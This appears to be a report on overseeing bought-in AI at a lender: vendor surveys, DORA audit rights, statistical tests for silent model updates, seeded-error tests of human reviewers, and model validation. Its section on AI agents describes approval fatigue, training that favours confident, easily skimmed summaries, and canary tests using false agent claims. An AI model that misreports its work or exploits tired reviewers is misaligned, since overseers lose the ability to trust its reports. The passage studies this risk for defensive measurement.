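UK financial firms get a growing share of their AI from outside providers, according to successive surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) puts the share at 17 per cent of use cases in 2022 and a third in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, in the survey published in October 2026, the share was 39 per cent of AI systems and 53 per cent of those that firms rated as highly material.

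The figures rise consistently over three surveys, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and that most detailed findings come from 105 firms that answered the full survey.

The same survey gives a rare measure of the gap between compliance and understanding. Lewis Silkin reports that 94 per cent of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. For systems they had built, 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24 per cent for systems they had bought. For the bought systems, most relied instead on the vendor's assurances and contractual protections. Controls before deployment, such as human approval and vendor checks, were also much more common than monitoring afterwards. These figures are self-reported, and firms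 have little reason to understate their understanding, so the true figure for bought systems may be lower than 24 per cent.

Together with the growing share of bought systems, this supports the part of the Forvis Mazars claim about narrowing access.

Market concentration makes better terms harder to obtain. The three largest suppliers of AI models through APIs accounted for 54 per cent of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers for 79 per cent. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. A small lender that can't easily leave has little leverage to negotiate an audit clause.

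Public disclosure doesn't fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help run, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about the data and computing power used for training.

The average score fell from 58 to 40 partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The drop is therefore weak evidence that any one company became more secretive. The low score is more informative, since the average developer earned well under half of the available points.

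### Audit rights in contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives financial firms some help with contracts. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025, and it also covers their suppliers of digital services. Article 30 sets out what contracts between the firms and these suppliers must contain.

Every such contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, set out termination rights and require the supplier to cooperate with the firm's supervisors. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed level. The contract must include an exit plan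 with a transition period long enough for the firm to move elsewhere.

On paper, this removes one of the five limits entirely and reduces another. In practice, it may do less for model oversight than the wording suggests:

- The stronger rights depend on the function being critical or important, and the firm makes that judgement first. A lender might classify its credit model this way but not the language model that summarises payslips for the reviewer.
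- The lender's contract may be with a software company that rents the model from a developer. Its audit rights then reach the software company directly, and reach the developer only if the contracts further down the chain pass them on.
- If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance. For a model that thousands of companies share, this could mean a certificate or a report from the provider's own auditor.
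- DORA is about operational resilience, meaning whether services keep running and stay secure. Article 30 doesn't mention weights, training data or reasoning traces, so a provider could argue that an inspection of its data centre meets the obligation.

A supplier would have to notify the lender of an update that threatened the agreed service levels. But if those levels cover only uptime and response speed, an updated model that answers promptly but makes twice as many mistakes still meets them. The lender should therefore have the contract cover model behaviour too, for example by setting a maximum error rate on an agreed set of cases and requiring 30 days' notice before any change of version.

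Firms may struggle to get such terms quickly. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports participants' view that negotiations were slower because AI providers varied in how well they knew financial regulation. Several participants suggested that the Bank could bring firms and providers together to agree minimum standards. These would especially help smaller firms, which can't negotiate terms of their own.

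### Detecting a silent change from outside

A deployer with only black-box access can still find out whether a model has got worse. The lender could choose 500 past cases with known correct answers, keep them secret from the provider and run them through the model every week.

Suppose the model gets 20 cases wrong in the first week (4 per cent) and 40 wrong after a silent update (8 per cent). A two-proportion test compares this difference with the variation that chance would produce:

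- The combined error rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 0.06.
- The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is √(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.015.
- The test statistic z is the difference divided by the standard error: 0.04 / 0.015, or about 2.7.

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the lender has good reason to contact its provider. The usual cut-off for z is 1.96, and chance alone produces a larger value in about one comparison in 20. A lender that tests every week should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should rerun the panel before it complains.

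The same calculation would miss a smaller change, such as a rise in errors from 4 to 6 per cent, which gives a z of only about 1.5. The lender would need nearly 1,900 cases a week to detect a rise of that size four times out of five.

The lender can detect smaller changes without adding cases. The two-proportion test treats each week as a separate sample, but the lender runs the same 500 cases each week and can compare the results case by case. Suppose errors rise from 20 to 30 because 12 cases went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which was designed for such pairs, divides the difference between 12 and 2 by the square root of their sum. This gives 10 / √14, or about 2.7, so the test detects the smaller change as well.

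Rare problems are harder to catch. If an update causes errors only for a type of applicant who makes up one in 1,000 cases, a random panel of 500 cases has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. The lender's reviewer, who handles 400 cases a day, would see about two such applicants a week. The overall error rate can also stay level while the model improves for salaried applicants and gets worse for the self-employed. The lender should therefore keep separate panels for groups it has reason to worry about. It should also compare each week's results with both the original baseline and the previous week's results, because weekly comparisons alone could miss a slow decline.

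Other methods detect changes in the model even if its accuracy has not changed. *You've Changed* (2025) collects samples of a model's text at different times and uses a statistical test to judge whether they came from the same model. The test needs fairly large samples, and the paper suggests developers could share the cost through community-run observatories.

The project that found the 37 suspected changes used a cheaper method. It records the probabilities that the model gives to its next word, which shift when the model changes even if the chosen word stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* puts the cost at about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But the cheaper method needs grey-box access, because the provider has to share the probabilities.

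*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement. It searches for inputs on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs. A tiny change to the model can noticeably shift how often each output appears, so the lender only has to track those frequencies. The paper reports accuracy comparable to grey-box methods at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best black-box method.

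A lender could run one of these checks every day and, whenever it detects a change, run the full panel to find out whether the change matters for loans. Neither test would establish the cause, which might be a fault in the software that reads the payslips rather than in the credit model. In June, members of the AI Consortium pointed out that AI products often combine several models, which suppliers can update independently, and recommended testing the parts as well as the whole.

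### Who can compel access

Public authorities can demand more than customers can. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their products. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, to evaluate the model itself through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

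These powers could allow white-box inspections that no bank could arrange. But they are for checking whether the provider follows the rules and for investigating serious risks across the EU. They don't give the lender its own access, and the Commission is unlikely to investigate why one credit product treats self-employed applicants badly.

The UK has a separate regime for suppliers that many financial firms depend on. Regulators can supervise such a supplier directly once the Treasury designates it a critical third party. The regime was in force when the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reviewed it in 2026, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

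A legal right of access doesn't guarantee access, as European researchers have found with social media. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a route to data from very large platforms. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) reviewed platform policies up to December 2024 and found that X had ended its academic programme and charged up to $5,000 a month for data, while Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool. All four platforms it studied closely still gave commercial partners extensive access. Social media data is different from a model's weights, and the platforms may have improved since, but a deployer or auditor with a new right of access should find out whether anyone has managed to use it.

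Courts can also order disclosure, but a claimant often needs evidence to show why she should be allowed to examine the system, and she can't get that evidence without examining it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng call this a "Catch-22" in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*.

Two US criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, show that access to source code can depend heavily on the judge and on luck. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused to give the defence the code, partly because published descriptions of the method and validation studies were available. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies on which the prosecution relied. The defence could also point out that a code audit of a similar program, FST, had revealed an undocumented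 design choice that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without that audit, the defence would have had a much weaker argument.

Human review can become a reason to refuse access. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant challenged the use of Chinook, software that displays applicants' information to immigration officers. The authorities said the officers made the decisions themselves. The court did not grant access to the spreadsheets, which the authorities deleted daily, or to the officers' working notes. A lender could make the same argument even if its reviewer approved whatever appeared on her screen. Cen and colleagues selected these cases to show how the obstacles work, so the cases don't show how often courts refuse access.

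AI developers sometimes grant access voluntarily. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that all publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had been black-box, apart from limited documentation. OpenAI's recent agreement to let Goodfire study the inside of its models goes further, but a company that grants access voluntarily can generally narrow it later.

### Providers' reasons for refusing

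Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor that obtained the weights could copy a model that was expensive to build, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information. Casper and colleagues also mention a less respectable reason: an inspection might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to embarrassment or lawsuits. An outsider can't easily tell which reason is behind a refusal, but can propose a form of access that addresses the stated concern and see how the provider responds.

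A provider worried about theft of its model's weights can keep them on its own servers and run analyses that auditors send in. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It needs careful design, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model before the provider runs them on the real one, or work in a secure room at the provider's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, where the security concerns are at least as serious.

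Financial auditors already handle trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules limit the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues note that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

For personal data, Burnat and Davidson suggest secure enclaves and differential privacy. Secure enclaves are protected systems where researchers can analyse records without taking them away. Differential privacy adds calculated noise to results so that they reveal very little about any individual. The noise makes findings about small groups less reliable, so this method is better for checking overall approval rates than for finding errors that affect a few dozen applicants.

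Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, the lender doesn't need the weights if the provider agrees to suppress "self-employed" inside the model and report how the recommendations change. The lender would have to trust the provider to run the test honestly, so it should ask for an independent auditor to be present.

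## Testing whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The lender needs its provider's cooperation to look inside the model, but it can test on its own whether its reviewers notice the model's mistakes. Researchers have run similar tests on doctors, recruiters and bankers. The results are mostly discouraging but vary by task.

### Doctors with a failing heart-sound classifier

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants beforehand that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent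 to 60, then 50, then zero.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI's recommendations in the last block were all wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they overrode the AI. They therefore rejected 58 per cent of the wrong recommendations on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

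Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers held steady throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, these participants' final answers, given after they saw the AI's, were less accurate than their first answers, so they must have abandoned more right answers than wrong ones.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI's performance had declined, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

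They propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as the person alone. The participants failed the first standard when the AI was good, because always agreeing with it would have scored 90 per cent in the first block. They failed the second when the AI was bad.

The trial was small and took place in a laboratory. A drop from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases is unusual, and real faults may be subtler. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture, so they cannot tell which change caused the final result. Real clinicians are often tired or short of time.

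### Recruiters and bankers with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

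About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce nationality bias.

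Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it too readily. The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but they were no more likely to do so when it came from the discriminatory system, so an overseer can be sceptical of a system and still fail to correct its particular faults.

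The choices were simpler than real hiring or lending, and the stakes were a few euros. But a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants choosing three of five candidates to interview tended to reproduce the bias in the advice they received.

### Where people and AI do better together

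Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that concluded that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones. This is good evidence that AI can help doctors but weaker evidence about oversight, because the analysis compares doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. It does not show how often a doctor finds a polyp that the software missed or correctly dismisses a false alarm.

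A closer example comes from child welfare in the UK, where experts corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, according to an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. One plausible reason for the difference is that child welfare staff often know things about a family that aren't in the algorithm's data, while the lender's reviewer usually has the same information as the model, or less.

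### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Legal authority doesn't prevent automation bias either. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on how to treat suspects, but they frequently followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendation.

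People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that observers detect fewer targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that most attempts to remove the effect have failed. The failed attempts include making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

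This makes human review less useful as AI systems improve. If the lender's model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the reviewer sees 20 errors among her 400 daily cases. If the provider cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, she sees four and will probably miss a larger share of them, though fewer errors may still reach customers overall. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, argues that the best combined performance may require a lower-quality AI, because people make less effort when the AI is good.

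Reviewers sometimes miss errors because they lack the information or time to catch them. If the software misreads a payslip and the reviewer's screen shows only the resulting income figure, she cannot see the error. At 72 seconds per case, she may not have time to open the payslip even if it is one click away. She may also never learn which of her past decisions were wrong. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained about this lack of feedback.

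Disagreeing with the system can also be risky for the reviewer. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A reviewer who approves a bad loan on the model's recommendation can blame the model, but she is responsible for the mistake if she wrongly overrides it. In the interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

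Finally, reviewers can lose the skill they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects current AI to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when they have to step in. Colonoscopy may be an example despite its good results, since Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of possible deskilling among doctors who had used AI.

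### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check them all. Each overrides 400, an override rate of 4 per cent. The first reads the files carefully, but the second overrides decisions at random, so about 5 per cent of the decisions she overrides are wrong, the same share as among all 10,000.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
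|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 400 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 380 (76%) | about 20 (4%) |
| Correct decisions overturned | 20 | about 380 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 140 | about 860 |

The last row assumes that an override turns a yes into a no, or the reverse. Without a reviewer, 500 decisions would have been wrong, so the random reviewer considerably increases the number of errors. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two reviewers apart.

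A change in the rate over time is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as review times that drop while approvals stay constant, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are worth collecting because most are already in the log. But they can't establish whether reviewers are catching errors, and a reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave each file open for longer.

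To settle it, the manager needs a test with seeded errors.

### Running a seeded-error test

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Good sources are complaints, reversed decisions and past audits. For the lender, one might be a monthly income of £4,500 that the software read as £45,000, or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. These are errors that somebody eventually caught, so they may be easier than average. The testers should add some that nobody has reported, such as a sound self-employed applicant whom the model scores as a bad risk. Two experts should agree on the right answer for every case before it goes in.

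2. **Hide them among real cases.** Planted files need the same layout, the same kinds of documents and the same mix of applicants as the rest. The testers should spread them thinly. Three a day among 400 cases gives 60 in 20 working days and barely changes how often the reviewer meets an error. She should know that her employer runs such tests, but not when or in which files.

3. **Stop them reaching anyone.** A person outside the review team keeps the list of planted files, and the software blocks them from producing a letter, a payment or an entry on a credit record. The testers should try out this block before the first real session. If a planted file is an altered copy of a real application, the original must go through the normal process separately.

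4. **Count catches and false alarms.** A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so the catch rate means little alone. To measure false alarms, the experts also confirm a sample of ordinary cases in which the model was right, and the testers count how many of these the reviewer overturns. An error counts as caught only if she changes the outcome, because a worried comment in the file doesn't help the applicant.

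5. **Report the uncertainty.** Sixty errors are a sample, and another 60 would give a somewhat different result.

Suppose the reviewer catches 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. A common way to calculate the range of plausible true rates is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

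For p = 0.75 and n = 60, this gives about 63 to 84 per cent. If the lender had required a catch rate of 70 per cent, it could not yet claim that the reviewer meets that requirement. Four times as many planted errors with the same catch rate would narrow the range to about 69 to 80 per cent.

The lender should not use small samples to rank its staff. If six reviewers share the 60 errors and one catches seven of her ten, her true rate could be from about 40 to 89 per cent. The pooled interval is also too narrow if reviewers' catch rates differ a lot, so the report should give each person's count next to the total.

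Suppose the same reviewer also overturns 12 of 600 correct decisions, or 2 per cent. In the earlier pile of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, she would catch about 375 errors and overturn about 190 correct decisions, leaving 315 wrong decisions instead of 500. But if the model made only 100 errors, she would catch 75 and overturn 198 correct decisions, leaving 223 wrong ones. The lender would then have done better to accept every output, unless missed errors did much more harm than false alarms. The doctors had the same problem in the first block of the heart-sound trial. A catch rate therefore has to be read together with the false-alarm rate and the model's own error rate.

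The test can also help explain a poor result. If reviewers catch far more errors when the payslip appears on the main screen, they were missing information. If they catch more in the morning than in the late afternoon, the likely cause is fatigue.

Errors of judgement are harder to plant than errors of fact. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that establishing whether a machine unduly influenced an overseer requires knowing the unbiased true outcome. For fairness, that outcome is disputed and may shift over time. For now, they consider expert testimony the only viable way to prove automation bias. In a seeded-error test, the testers know the true outcome for a misread payslip, but not for a dispute about whether using postcodes is fair.

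### The precedent in airport security

Airports have run seeded-error tests for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fake and records whether she found it. Many countries require it. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

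So a regulator can demand evidence of which errors reviewers catch, even in a busy workplace. It can also attach consequences to the result, which the AI Act does not do for the lender's reviewer.

But the fakes have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65 per cent) than in images of bags (8 per cent).

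Screeners at that airport had found 88 per cent of the projected threats. If they had spotted every unrealistic image because it looked odd, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been about 82 per cent, which is still good. A lender with less convincing fakes could overestimate its reviewers by more, because a planted loan file with an unusual font or a reference number out of sequence mainly tests whether reviewers can recognise a planted file.

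A lender can test only part of its reviewers' job this way, because some loan decisions are arguable, whereas in baggage screening everyone agrees on what counts as a gun.

### Reviewing AI agents

The lender might use an AI agent to collect an applicant's bank statements, contact her employer, update her record and draft a decision. If each of 30 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least one step is wrong.

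Agents often ask their users to approve actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop paying attention to what they approve. The user has to judge the agent's steps while doing her own work. She would need to read the agent's plans, its reasoning, the tools it chose and the instructions it gave them, and this record grows faster than she can follow. Experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the automated tests.

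*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions get longer. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and review other actions in batches. At the lender, the agent could collect documents freely but would have to stop for a human decision before it contacted an employer or sent a refusal.

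The document also allows developers to relax approval requirements once an agent has shown it is reliable. This makes sense if the evidence is independent. But if the evidence is a long record of approvals by tired users, the agent would gain freedom because nobody was checking it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop in training. When developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely.

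Testers can also use seeded errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, with agents. A tester could insert a false claim into an agent's summary that it had confirmed the applicant's job, leave the detailed log showing that it never contacted the employer, and see whether the reviewer opens the log. The agent needs its own canary, such as a request to summarise a file the tester has deleted. A trustworthy agent would report that it could not find the file.

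The paper bases its argument on earlier research on people and automation, and does not test these remedies on agents. The case for measuring reviewers' performance is still strong, because an organisation that relies on human approval to justify giving an agent more freedom needs to know how reliable that approval is.

### Checklists, experiments and Green's argument

A rule that requires human review may do harm if nobody tests the review. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, as a result, the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human creates a false sense of security. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability for the harm these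 algorithms cause. Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating these systems.

The first flaw is overstated as a general rule. Child welfare experts did correct bad advice, and the doctors in the heart-sound trial caught more than half of the AI's errors when it was always wrong. The second flaw remains even if reviewers catch some errors, as long as nobody knows how often they fail. If the lender has measured a catch rate of 75 per cent, it knows that about a quarter of errors get through and can decide whether that is acceptable. Without a measurement, it may approve a riskier model because a person will check the outputs, even if that check is what the OCC calls a nominal click.

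Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best one possible. They suggest that authorities test compliance with a checklist and add an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

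A seeded-error test takes little of the reviewers' time. Sixty planted cases at 72 seconds each take 72 minutes. Most of the expense is in preparing realistic files and agreeing on the correct answers. Several lenders with similar products could share a set of cases, as long as they kept it secret and renewed it regularly.

The checklist should come before the experiment. Langer and colleagues don't specify how often to repeat the experiment, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers. A large increase in caseload should be another, since it could invalidate a good result even if the system and staff stay the same.

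### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's answer is a popular idea with some support from earlier experiments, but it did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent interval for this difference from about 27 percentage points worse to 2 points better. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but good evidence against a large benefit in that setting.

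The method is still useful for measurement. If the lender's reviewer records her own decision first, the lender can count how often she then switches from a right decision to a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues add that the method may help preserve skill, though it takes more time.

Planting errors may improve detection. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10 per cent of the ordinary images contained one. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added images with a known target and gave feedback after each. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that it was largely confined to targets resembling the planted ones. Planting only misread payslips is therefore unlikely to help a lender's reviewers spot mistaken identities.

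The proportion of planted images was also high. Adding 50 images with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. Three planted files among 400 would probably affect reviewers' performance much less, which makes them suitable for measuring it. A lender that wants to improve performance may need to plant many more.

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to document, but these experiments provide little evidence that it works. The Joint Research Centre told its participants plainly what was wrong with the generic AI, and they followed it anyway. They received only a short warning, though, and a full course with practice on realistic errors and feedback may work better. The lender could find out by testing its reviewers before and after a course and comparing their results with those of colleagues who have not taken it yet.

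None of these experiments varied the caseload, so the argument for lowering it relies mainly on reasoning and on research about fatigue. The lender could easily test the effect by randomly assigning its reviewers to days with 400 or 200 cases, keeping the share of planted errors the same, and comparing the catch rates. It would need about 150 planted errors under each caseload to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent. If the catch rate is no higher with 200 cases, the lender can avoid the cost of hiring more reviewers and should look instead at what reviewers see on their screens, or at what happens to them when they disagree with the system.

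Some failures are better detected by people other than the reviewer. A reviewer who sees one file at a time is badly placed to notice that the model has become worse overall, and most of the doctors did not notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting such declines, because they can track results across many patients. At the lender, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent would show up in the next weekly test on the panel of 500 past cases.

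## Testing whether independent validators can change a decision about the model

If the weekly panel shows that the lender's model has got worse, somebody still has to persuade the lender to fix it or stop using it. At a bank, validators usually do this. An assessor needs to know whether the validators can find serious faults and whether the bank acts on their findings.

### What effective challenge requires

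According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge, or critical review that can get a model changed, depends on three things:

- **Incentives.** Validators need a reason to look for faults. Separation from the developers helps, and so do pay and a workplace culture that reward criticism. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has a reason to look away.
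- **Competence.** Validators need modelling skills and knowledge of the business. A good statistician who has never read a loan file may not realise how irregular self-employed income can be.
- **Influence.** Validators need formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that effective challenge loses its value if any of the three is missing. This seems right, since a skilled validator without influence writes accurate reports that nobody acts on. An assessor therefore shouldn't let a high mark for competence make up for a low one for influence.

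The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and replaced the 2011 guidance, recommends that validators have expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change. A validator who is independent of the developers may still have no incentive to find faults. The revised guidance mentions conflicts of interest but, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), drops the earlier detail on pay, reporting lines and explicit authority to challenge developers.

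The agencies now judge validation by how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than by where validators sit in the organisation. That is sensible, but they also dropped the 2011 text's most useful test of influence, a pattern of cases where validation had changed a model or its use. An assessor can still ask for those cases.

Complaints from the business side cannot replace validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. For example, a sales manager will object if the model refuses too many applicants but has little reason to do so if it approves too many.

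### How a validator examines a model

Validators have four main methods, and they lose much less from a vendor's secrecy in some than in others.

| Method | What the validator does | What remains possible with only a vendor's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviews the design, the choice of inputs and the training data | Requesting documents and test results; changing inputs to see how the model behaves |
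| Comparison with another model | Runs the same cases through a simpler or rival model and investigates disagreements | Nearly all of it |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares predictions with what later happened | Nearly all of it, using the lender's own customers |
| Stress cases | Tries extreme values, unusual combinations and bad economic conditions | Most of it, if the contract allows enough test cases |

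The assessment of conceptual soundness is weakened most. The lender's validator could change inputs and find that the model treats self-employed applicants harshly, but could not find out why. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to require evidence from vendors about design, testing and limitations, and to rely more on the other methods where they could not see the code. If the vendor refuses to provide this evidence, the validation report should list the design as untested, even if the model's outputs are good.

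A validator can quickly find cases worth reviewing by comparing models. Suppose the new model and the lender's old scorecard give different decisions on 600 of 10,000 past applications. One of the two must be wrong in each of those cases, so a sample of the 600 will probably reveal more than a sample of all 10,000. Agreement on the other 9,400 is less conclusive, because both models may have learned the same mistakes from the same past lending.

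Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, which compares forecasts with results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, the lender should expect about 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7, so the total should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95 per cent of years. A total of 130 would need an explanation, but the model might not be at fault, since the closure of one large local employer could push many borrowers into default together.

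A validator should check the predicted level of risk as well as the ranking. A model that predicts half of every borrower's true risk still ranks borrowers correctly and has the same AUC as an accurate model, but the lender would lose twice as much as it had planned for.

Stress cases show where a model stops being reliable. The 2011 guidance recommends varying several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions. This would have exposed the combined effect of income and postcode that the SHAP chart did not show. The lender then has to act on the results. For example, if the model behaves erratically for incomes above £200,000, the lender could send those applications to an experienced underwriter.

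### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A back-test of a five-year loan takes five years. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested complementing the full test with early-warning measures. The lender could count missed payments in the first three months, although this would not catch borrowers who get into trouble in year three.

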